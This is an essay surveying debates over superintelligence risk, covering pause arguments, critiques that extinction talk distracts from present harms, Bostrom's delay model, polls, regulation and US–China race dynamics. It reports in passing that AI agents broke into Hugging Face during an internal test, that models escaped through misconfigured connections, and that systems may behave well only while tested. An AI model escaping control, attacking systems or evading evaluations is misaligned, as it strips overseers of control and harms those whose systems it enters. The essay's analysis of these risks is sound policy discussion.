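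If the risk is 0.1 per cent, stopping is not justified unless AI would bring very little benefit. At 1 per cent, the case for a pause depends on how much people would learn from it and how many deaths AI could prevent, and reasonable people can disagree about both. At 10 per cent, the case for a pause is strong. Even if AI would end all deaths, waiting is worthwhile for as long as every fifteen months of delay cuts the risk by at least one percentage point. Someone who thinks nothing could be learned without building the next system would still object, and would have to choose between accepting the 10 per cent risk and giving up advanced AI altogether. A permanent ban is harder to justify than a pause at any of these levels, because its supporters also have to show that nobody will ever find a way to make the risk acceptable.

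A halt also has to include everyone who could build the system. One company that stops while its rivals continue gives up the benefits and may not reduce the risk. In a July 2026 interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord said the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence. He expects the danger to become visible as AI improves, so leaders who fear for their own families and countries will no longer need an argument about probabilities.

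## What it costs to heed the warning

So far, caution has taken money and time. Many critics also complain that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI is already doing, serves the companies selling AI, and leads governments to pass bad laws, and that delay keeps sick people waiting for cures.

### Harms happening now

The best-known critics of this kind are the linguist Emily Bender, the sociologist Alex Hanna, and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who once co-led Google's research on AI ethics. They point to harms that people can document today, such as software that treats job applicants or welfare claimants unfairly. In their view, stories about a machine that might one day kill everyone distract from these harms and from the companies responsible. The journal *Nature* made a similar argument in a 2023 editorial. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, quotes its advice to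 stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this complaint on 10,800 people. They ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024, two in the United States and one split equally between the United States and Britain. One group read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, each with a short introduction. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a fourth read nothing. Everyone then rated what AI might do.

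The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which people thought more likely than catastrophe whatever they had read. One result favoured the critics: in the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms about 0.4 points lower on a ten-point scale. But this difference was only marginally significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests, and it did not appear in the third and largest experiment.

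Five headlines are much less exposure than years of news coverage. The experiments also measured what individuals think, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that they do not establish the effects on institutions, funding and regulators. If a regulator with ten engineers assigns three of them to extinction scenarios, three fewer people are available to check hiring software for bias, even if the public is still worried about it.

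Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) argues that critics often mistake the cause of the hype. ChatGPT's success attracted investment in AI, and that investment made people worry about where AI was heading, so the worry need not have produced the hype. The paper accepts that warnings can distract when they are very abstract and play down present harms.

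Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, complains that safety concerns "completely hijacked" the public conversation about AI that September, which is probably fair. But one of the triggers was the attack on Hugging Face, a real event, so actual harms are becoming harder to separate from feared ones. Campaigners also have a practical reason to talk about both. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern rises more when campaigns talk about jobs, relationships and mental health than when they talk about extinction.

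### Who gains from the warning

A company that says its product might end the world is also saying that the product is extremely powerful, which may impress investors. Regulation could also help large companies. If every developer had to pay $5 million for a safety audit, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of it, but one with $10 million would spend half.

*The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) describes technology "prophets" who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people able to protect humanity from it. Stratechery's *Technology and Society* argues that Dario Amodei's proposal to pace the development of the most advanced AI is unrealistic and mostly aimed at political control of the technology. Fortune (2026) reports that some people called the Hugging Face attack a marketing stunt.

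The stunt theory is the easiest to reject. Outside investigators confirmed what the agents had done. *AI 185 Preference Cascade*, a September 2026 news roundup, also reports that OpenAI had decided not to disclose an earlier, related incident, which a company seeking publicity would have announced.

Marketing also doesn't explain why some people gave something up to speak. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could talk freely about the dangers. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to promise not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them. Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in 2026 is another example. The motives of those who stay are harder to judge. Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, reports that about 1,337 employees of the leading laboratories asked the American government to help them pace AI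 progress. Many of them probably own shares that would lose value if their company slowed down alone, but a slowdown that applied to every company might protect their own company's lead.

Companies' lobbying is a better guide to their interests. When California considered a bill in 2024 that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophes, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, while Anthropic asked for changes and then gave it cautious support. If these companies were warning about AI to obtain regulation, most of them passed up a chance to get it. The record better fits the suspicion that executives like to warn about AI in general but want to keep the decisions about it for themselves.

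*The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026) concludes that the executives may be self-serving and that dismissing the danger could still be catastrophic. This seems right, because a warning can be true even if it profits the people who give it. A critic who thinks the warning is false has to argue about the technology, as Newport (2026) does in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. Newport says that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence, that larger language models won't be nearly enough, and that talk of AI improving itself is a way of avoiding the technical questions. The first two points may be correct. The third has become harder to defend now that AI does a substantial share of the research at the laboratories, though most of the figures for that share come from the laboratories themselves.

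### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, makes the fullest case that the warning leads to bad policy. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed nearly everything, but over decades and under human control.

"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes between inventing AI methods, developing products from them, and getting people to adopt those products. Invention can be quick, but the other two stages are slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous. AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars took more than two decades because they had to learn on roads with people on them. A widely used program for detecting sepsis did well in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.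 In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electricity because owners first had to redesign the buildings around it.

They argue that the important factor in controlling AI is power, meaning the ability to change the world, and that intelligence alone does not bring it. People can decide how much power to give a capable system, using tools that already exist in other kinds of engineering. These include audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and the rule of "least privilege", under which a program gets access only to what its task requires. The essay predicts that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests, which would limit its ability to get people to lift these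 controls.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could establish whether it is. They give the example of a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it stole them or ignored traffic laws, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it run a factory. They regard deception by AI systems as an engineering problem that developers can tackle partly with other AI.

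They therefore reject nonproliferation, their term for policies that keep powerful AI in few hands, such as licences for developers or a ban on open-weight models, which anyone can download. The knowledge is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper, so enforcement would have to become harsher every year. If nonproliferation worked, everyone would depend on a few companies' models, and a single flaw or theft could affect everyone. They prefer resilience, which means preparing society to absorb harm from any source. Against fraudulent emails, for example, good filters work better than trying to stop a model from writing persuasive messages, because a thief's request can look the same as a salesman's.

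*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) answers the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts its view of the labour market but thinks the risks may justify extraordinary restrictions. The paper argues that nuclear nonproliferation has needed decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, even though bombs require enriched uranium, and that AI has no equally scarce ingredient. It puts the gap between the best models and those available to anyone at a few months at most. It also cites the American government's past restrictions on encryption software, which were imposed in the name of public safety. The government later relented, and encryption made online banking possible.

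In the update, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge the weakness of resilience as an alternative. It requires legislatures, agencies, hospitals and schools to do a great deal of unglamorous work, and the federal government has done little of it. They suspect this is why emergency powers look attractive.

### How the essay fares after 2026

The accidents of 2026 partly support them. An article from the University of Sydney describes the Hugging Face attack as a gross failure of security at OpenAI rather than an emerging superintelligence. Least-privilege access and better monitoring might well have stopped it. Anthropic's models also got out through a misconfigured connection in most of the known cases. No economy collapsed, and people switched the agents off without needing a new science of machine minds.

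Two other parts of the essay did worse. OpenAI's agents attacked during an internal test, before any customer had adopted them, which counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the risks come mainly from deploying AI and that slow adoption therefore gives people time. Anthropic's staff found the less restrained version of Mythos 5 more usable, and the company released it, though Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to favour well-controlled systems because unreliable ones are bad for business. The paperclip robot's faults show up during a trivial errand, but Anthropic's tests before release gave no warning of how badly Mythos 5 could behave.

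In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July address to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) defended the theory as correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement. Narayanan thinks people should take that possibility seriously, but that no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everybody out of work. Someone who expects such a discontinuity can therefore accept most of the essay as an account of the years before it.

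*AI is not normal technology* similarly objects that gradual early effects do not show that a technology will keep behaving like earlier ones. Its author still thinks Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right, reasoning that slowing down would leave defenders weaker than attackers.

### Sixty-two million deaths a year

A superintelligence that cured disease and ageing could save most of the 62 million people who now die every year. Given this, Bostrom asks how long people should delay building one while research makes AI safer, counting only the interests of those now alive.

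In a simple version of the trade-off, a superintelligence launched today would have a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone, and safety research cuts that risk by a tenth every year. Waiting one year lowers the risk to 18 per cent, which prevents 164 million expected deaths in a population of 8.2 billion. The delay causes at most 62 million deaths, so waiting is clearly better. But each further year reduces the risk by less, and after nine or ten years, with the risk at about 7.5 per cent, another year would cause more deaths than it prevented.

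On the same two assumptions, Bostrom's basic formula recommends waiting only about eight months. The difference arises mainly because he converts an average of 40 remaining years of life into a constant 1 in 40 chance of dying each year. Across the whole population, that rate would mean more than 200 million deaths a year, over three times the real number. Most people alive today are young enough to survive a delay of several years, so the formula greatly exaggerates the harm of a short one.

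In his more elaborate models, people should wait less if life after superintelligence would be much better than life now, and longer if they dislike gambling with the years they already have. The old and the sick have reason to want superintelligence sooner than the young and healthy do. He favours pausing once AGI exists, because researchers could then study the actual system, and he expects the first weeks or months of that work to be the most productive.

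Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. If it came too early, people might see no benefit and refuse to pause again when it mattered. Work might move to military programmes or less careful countries. Chips and better algorithms could accumulate during the pause, causing AI to advance suddenly once the pause ended.

Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide ban with no fixed end. They expect a superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone, including the people it might have cured, so they think the delay would lose nothing. In Bostrom's model, too, never launching is the best choice in the extreme case where disaster is nearly certain and research barely reduces the risk.

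In the online discussion of Bostrom's paper, Kulveit complained that the model leaves out people's wishes for their children and for the world after they die. Another reader pointed out that some outcomes are worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the machines. Häggström is 58, so he has more to gain from a quick cure for ageing than most people, but he regards the race to superintelligence as a threat to his chances of reaching 65.

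Medicine could also advance without superintelligence. Bostrom agreed in the discussion that progress against ageing would make a longer wait worthwhile, and he hopes AI short of superintelligence might help with it. A ban limited to superintelligence would still allow that research, but a ban on all advanced AI might not.

### Cheap precautions and expensive ones

Narayanan and Kapoor call many of their proposals "no regret" policies, meaning they would help whatever AI turns out to be. They include incident reporting, whistleblower protection, early-warning systems, funding for research on risks, and stronger defences for hospitals and power grids. Most people who fear a takeover want these too. Other measures would be expensive mistakes if the fear proved groundless.

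| Measure | Benefit if the danger is real | Loss if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | developers may find dangerous conduct in time | staff time and a short delay |
| Incident reporting | other companies learn from each failure | paperwork and embarrassment |
| Better computer security | agents find fewer ways out, and thieves fewer ways in | little, since it also stops human criminals |
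| A ban on open-weight models | fewer people can misuse powerful AI | less competition, and less research by outsiders |
| Emergency powers over AI companies | governments can stop a dangerous project quickly | officials gain a power they may abuse or never give back |
| A worldwide ban lasting decades | nobody builds a superintelligence | cures arrive decades late |

The first three measures are worth having under every view described here, but they may not be enough. A system that behaves well only during testing would pass the tests, and a company can report only the incidents it notices.

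The two camps disagree most sharply about open-weight models. Narayanan and Kapoor want them widely available so that defenders have good tools and no company becomes too powerful, but they acknowledge that this could make a superintelligence harder to control. They advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course. Both sides could fund that readiness now. Governments could train inspectors, work out how to verify that large computing centres are idle, and agree on what evidence would trigger a pause. *AI 185 Preference Cascade* reports that two members of Congress proposed an outright ban on superintelligence in September 2026. With these preparations, a halt would be quicker to arrange than that ban, and the preparations themselves would not delay a cure.

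## How the press, the public and governments have treated the warning

Most people have come across the argument about superintelligence in newspapers and open letters rather than in philosophy books. Over eleven years, the letters went from calling for more research to calling for a ban, and the people willing to sign them changed.

### Three public statements

Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek wrote their 2014 article for The Independent when *Transcendence*, a film about a superintelligent machine, was in cinemas. Only Russell worked in AI, and the other three were physicists. They warned that dismissing such machines as science fiction might be the worst mistake in history. They complained that hardly anyone outside a few non-profit institutes was doing serious research on the danger, and urged people to ask what they could do to improve the odds. They did not propose any law or limit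 on AI.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, published a one-sentence statement calling on the world to give the danger of extinction by AI the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that many of the experts who signed were independent of the industry, so a wish to advertise AI cannot explain all the signatures. But the statement proposed no specific measures, so signing it did not commit anyone to supporting regulation.

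The *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 was much more specific. The Future of Life Institute, which had also organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, asked for the development of superintelligence to be prohibited until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supported it. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, along with Apple's cofounder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Donald Trump. The heads of the three AI companies had not signed when it appeared.

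That isn't necessarily hypocrisy, since someone can believe that AI might cause extinction and also that a ban would fail or hand the technology to somebody worse. Still, the joint statement these executives did sign required nothing of them.

### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned. He wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that both companies were "gambling with our lives". His post had more than 115 million views a day later, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), and Fortune (2026) soon reported over 150 million. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance of this at more than 10 per cent within ten years.

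Coxon's argument was narrower than many summaries of it. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* explains that he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure around it, but did not call it fake. He also thought private companies should not decide by themselves whether to build this kind of AI.

Insiders had issued similar warnings for years, so Lichtenberg (2026) asked, in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, why this one spread. Several things probably helped. Coxon had left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he could say that he had nothing to gain from "juicing up" its valuation. Hubinger still worked there, and a company's own safety researcher rarely confirms such an accusation in public. The summer's break-ins had also given reporters specific events to write about.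 Coxon told *Wired* that incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face had helped spur him to speak.

None of this makes him right, since a person can give up a fortune for a mistaken belief. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain, wrongly, that runaway self-improvement was only months away.

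### What the coverage conveyed

The press conveyed one part of the argument better than any other, the claim that AI could kill everyone, because it fitted in a headline. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* added a joke that Hubinger's figure was just below the odds of the Jets, an American football team, reaching the playoffs. The press also reported the claim about how fast AI could advance. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* explained recursive self-improvement near the top, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted Coxon's prediction of systems that could "hack anything" and "revolutionize any field overnight".

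The press covered the claim about goals less well. Most outlets quoted passages saying that AI will be extremely powerful and could kill us, without explaining why it would. Readers who have never heard of instrumental convergence have to guess the reason, and will probably guess that the machine turns evil. Hall did better in Scientific American's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, telling readers that the fears centre on alignment and explaining the term.

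Reporters mostly treated human obsolescence as a separate story about jobs. In October the Associated Press interviewed a Minnesota truck driver who could picture driverless trucks running on his highway day and night. He was describing machines that work as intended, which is a different danger from Coxon's, but both are part of the case for taking the singularity seriously.

Press coverage also blurred the dates. Coxon wrote about the end of the decade, a little over three years away, while Hubinger's estimate covered the next ten years. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) opened by reporting that three Anthropic researchers had warned that AI could destroy humans "this decade". A reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that Hubinger had given a 10 per cent chance of this happening by 2030.

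The coverage was weakest on what anyone should do. One of Fortune's AI reporters complained that posts like Coxon's leave the public "unsettled, anxious, and unsure what to do next". Volker Türk, the United Nations' human rights chief, did urge countries that week to put "cast-iron guarantees" of AI safety in place before it is too late (Fortune, 2026). Taken literally, his request would rule out building a superintelligence, because nobody knows how to guarantee that one would be safe.

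### Security experts and worried employees

Computer-security experts were calmer about the summer's events. Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the security company Trail of Bits, told Hall that the incidents so far "have generally been security incidents". He thinks that if the immediate problem is AI agents getting into systems they should not touch, better security is a more attainable first step than alignment, which he admits looks much harder than his own work. In August, more than 100 organisations signed an open letter, released by OpenAI, calling for collective action on cyberdefence.

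The same article also gives a reason to be less calm. Security teams developed their methods against human attackers, who have to sleep. Nidhi Aggarwal, of the security company HackerOne, imagined 10,000 agents working out how to cooperate, and said a collective that motivated and clever "will figure out a way". Dinaburg declined to make predictions. His advice suits the accidents that have already happened, and Coxon would be unlikely to object to tighter security. They disagree about whether it would work against much stronger systems, and the recorded incidents can't settle that.

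In November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. According to the report, both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

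OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, but that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The attack on Hugging Face supports Anthropic's point about internal models, because it came from an internal test. The employees' fears are harder to judge because they concern models the public cannot examine.

### What Americans told pollsters

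*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University poll released on 30 September, reports that 73 per cent of American adults were very concerned (38) or somewhat concerned (35) that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. Other pollsters have worded their questions about extinction quite differently.

| Poll | Sample | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
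| YouGov, April 2023 | 20,810 adults | concern that AI will end the human race | 46% |
| YouGov, November 2023 | 1,989 adults | the same | 43% |
| YouGov, late 2024 | 1,110 adults | the same | 36% |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | whether AI is likely to cause extinction | 27% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | adults nationwide | concern that AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

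The last two rows do not show a rise from 27 to 73 per cent in four months. "Could potentially threaten" is a very weak phrase, and people can be somewhat concerned about something they think improbable. YouGov's question, which asks "how concerned, if at all" people are about the possibility, has a similar problem. A comment on the forum post *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it* notes that an answer may reflect how probable someone thinks the outcome is, or only how bad it would be.

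YouGov has repeated its question, so its own figures can be compared over time. YouGov (2023) found 46 per cent very or somewhat concerned in April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, and 43 per cent that November. The figure was down to 36 per cent in late 2024, according to MarketingProfs, then rose again after March 2025. Nearly all the growth since 2023 seems to be on the left. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 per cent.

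People may fear extinction from AI and still vote on other issues. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27 per cent of voters in The Argument's poll thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Most of them, a quarter of all voters, did not name AI as one of their two top issues. The remaining 2 per cent or so who did were only around 7 per cent of those who expected extinction, hardly more than the 6 per cent of all voters who named AI.

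Perhaps many of them did not really mean it, or perhaps they saw no candidate offering to do anything about it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that few Americans think either party has an advantage in handling AI, which would fit the second explanation. The Argument's poll also came before the summer's break-ins and Coxon's resignation.

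The public is much clearer on policy. Quinnipiac found that 86 per cent would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. In the same poll, 81 per cent put safety above staying at the forefront of innovation, while 14 per cent chose innovation (Civita, 2026, *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival*).

Support for halting AI development depends on what other options a poll offers. A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a ban, found that just under two-thirds of respondents wanted an immediate pause until advanced AI is proven safe. When Quinnipiac also offered slowing down as an option, 47 per cent chose it, and only 30 per cent wanted companies to stop until their systems could be evaluated. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from 18 September, also found that Americans wanted to slow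 development but not stop it. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. But when Quinnipiac asked which danger concerned respondents more, 52 per cent chose people using AI to do harm and 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents.

### From "hoax" to Accord

In 2025 the Trump administration adopted an AI plan built around fewer regulations. An executive order of 2 June 2026 modestly increased oversight of the most advanced models but kept that approach, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See AI’s Promise. They Just Don’t Trust It*. On 14 September, six days after Coxon resigned, Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026).

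The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed with Trump, followed fifteen days later. An executive order issued the same day told federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence" but did not change the legal definition, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). The accord's name therefore suggests more than it should, since under that usage the term includes even simple AI such as spam filters.

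Deadlines for the Accord were set in December. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies may have to choose their auditors before those standards exist.

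Trump's tone has changed more than his policy. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). Outside auditors might do a lot of good if they can see the unreleased models. But a company that broke its promise would face embarrassment and probably no other penalty under the Accord itself.

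### Beijing and the summits

That same month *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). It warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). The essay has no legal force and doesn't show what Chinese laboratories are doing, but it weakens the claim that only Americans worry about these risks.

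The United States and China have also begun to talk about AI. After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In November Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. Catherine Thorbecke writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, and that China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control". The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

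### Which rules are binding

Europe's rules go further than anything in the Accord. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that sell the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks and to report serious incidents. The European Commission published a code of practice in July 2025 to help companies comply. The code lists loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, among the risks companies must examine. The Act applies even to companies that decline to sign the code, and the Commission can fine those that break it up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover.

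The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so it is a weak check on a model its developer never sells. This gap matters after the summer of 2026, and Axios's report suggests that such models may become more common. California's 2025 law on frontier AI partly covers this case by requiring the largest developers to give state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The dangers listed in the law include a model evading its developer's control.

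| Measure | What it covers | Force |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | assessing and reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents | binding, with fines |
| EU code of practice | loss of control as a named risk | voluntary, but helps show compliance with the Act |
| California's 2025 law | published safety plans, incident reports, risks from internal use | binding, with fines |
| White House Accord | safety teams and outside auditors | a promise |
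| US–China talks | dialogue, an incident channel, human control of AI | a promise, partly unwritten |

These laws require developers to look for danger, act on what they find and tell the authorities when something goes wrong, but none of them forbids building a superintelligence.

Governments have also paid for a shared account of the evidence, the International AI Safety Report 2026. More than 100 experts wrote it, led by Bengio and backed by over 30 countries. The report treats loss of control as a credible danger from future systems, but notes that experts disagree widely about how likely it is. It recommends no policies, and it came out in February, five months before the attack on Hugging Face.

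### Why people who accept the warning keep building

Coxon said his colleagues see the danger but continue because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. Politicians reason the same way about China. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI, and Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

A made-up example shows when this reasoning works. Two rivals each decide whether to race or hold back. The chance that people lose control of AI is 5 per cent if both hold back, 15 per cent if one races and 20 per cent if both do. If people keep control, the side that comes first gains 20 points and the side that comes second loses 40. Neither side gains or loses if both hold back, and each has an even chance of coming first if both race. The table gives the expected result for one side, depending on how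 bad it thinks losing control would be.

| Value of losing control | Both hold back | It races alone | Its rival races alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | −5 | +2 | −49 | −28 |
| −200 | −10 | −13 | −64 | −48 |
| −1,000 | −50 | −133 | −184 | −208 |

If losing control is scored at −100, each side does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and end up with −28 when they could have had −5. At −200, each side would hold back if it were sure the other would, so an agreement that both could verify would be enough to prevent a race. At −1,000, racing is a mistake even against a rival who is already racing.

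If coming second is worth −40, human extinction is surely worse than −100. Someone who fully accepts the warning therefore needs a further reason to race, such as the belief that defeat would be almost as bad as extinction. In a paper that Rendall and colleagues quote, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang draw a comparison with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". They fear that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind.

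The other possible reason is that a careful competitor makes the race safer, which is roughly how Anthropic has justified its existence. Suppose its entry cut the risk from 15 per cent to 10 instead of raising it to 20. In the bottom row, racing would then be worth −109, compared with −184 for standing aside. The case for racing therefore depends heavily on whether a careful company lowers the risk, through better research and a good example, or raises it by making everyone else hurry. Coxon evidently came to believe that it raises the risk.

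### The case against racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the argument to countries in June 2024. He wanted the United States to get well ahead of China, partly so that it could use some of its lead to work on alignment when AI development became dangerous. It could then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength.

Rendall and colleagues reply that this plan assumes too much. China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first, and then either accept American terms or be defeated with losses Americans could bear. The US government would also have to be willing to use its lead to work on safety, and they think the Trump administration has shown little concern for alignment. Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent, but an American monopoly on it might produce a dictator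 in the United States.

They see three dangers in a race. The United States might lose it, it might lead to war, or superintelligence might escape human control. War is a risk because AI is much harder to count than missiles, so each side could misjudge its own strength or fear that the other was about to pull ahead permanently. They doubt that either country would attack a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless, but that could change if one side's systems were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion. Leaders who regard superintelligence as science fiction are less likely to start a war over it but more likely to let it escape control.

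The third danger, which they consider new, is loss of control. A race leaves less time for alignment, takes money and people away from it, and encourages secrecy. It also gives the least cautious competitor the most influence over the outcome. If several developers each judge for themselves whether a system is safe to build, the one that most overestimates its safety goes ahead.

They also doubt that China is racing. As of October 2026 they saw neither the secrecy of the nuclear arms race nor public signs that China was trying to reach superintelligence first. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people and organisations associated with the United States created almost all of the story of a race. The American government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has allowed the chip maker Nvidia to sell advanced H200 processors to China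 under certain conditions. This is useful evidence, but a secret programme would show few public signs, and China could start racing later if it came to believe the story.

They are unsure whether countries could verify a ban or would accept the inspections it needs, and they expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. They put more hope in joint safety research and in each country sharing whatever it learns about alignment. The United States did something similar in the Cold War, when it told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Each country has a selfish reason to share, because none gains if a rival loses control of a superintelligence.

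Sharing would help only if there were something to share, and Anthropic still describes aligning extremely powerful models as unsolved. The paper is also mainly about countries, whereas the two companies Coxon accused are both based in San Francisco. Congress could slow both with one law, without a treaty or inspections in China. It would first have to decide how much of the American lead it was willing to give up. In the Associated Press's October poll, about 8 in 10 Americans thought keeping AI under human control was highly important, while fewer than half thought the same of competing with China.
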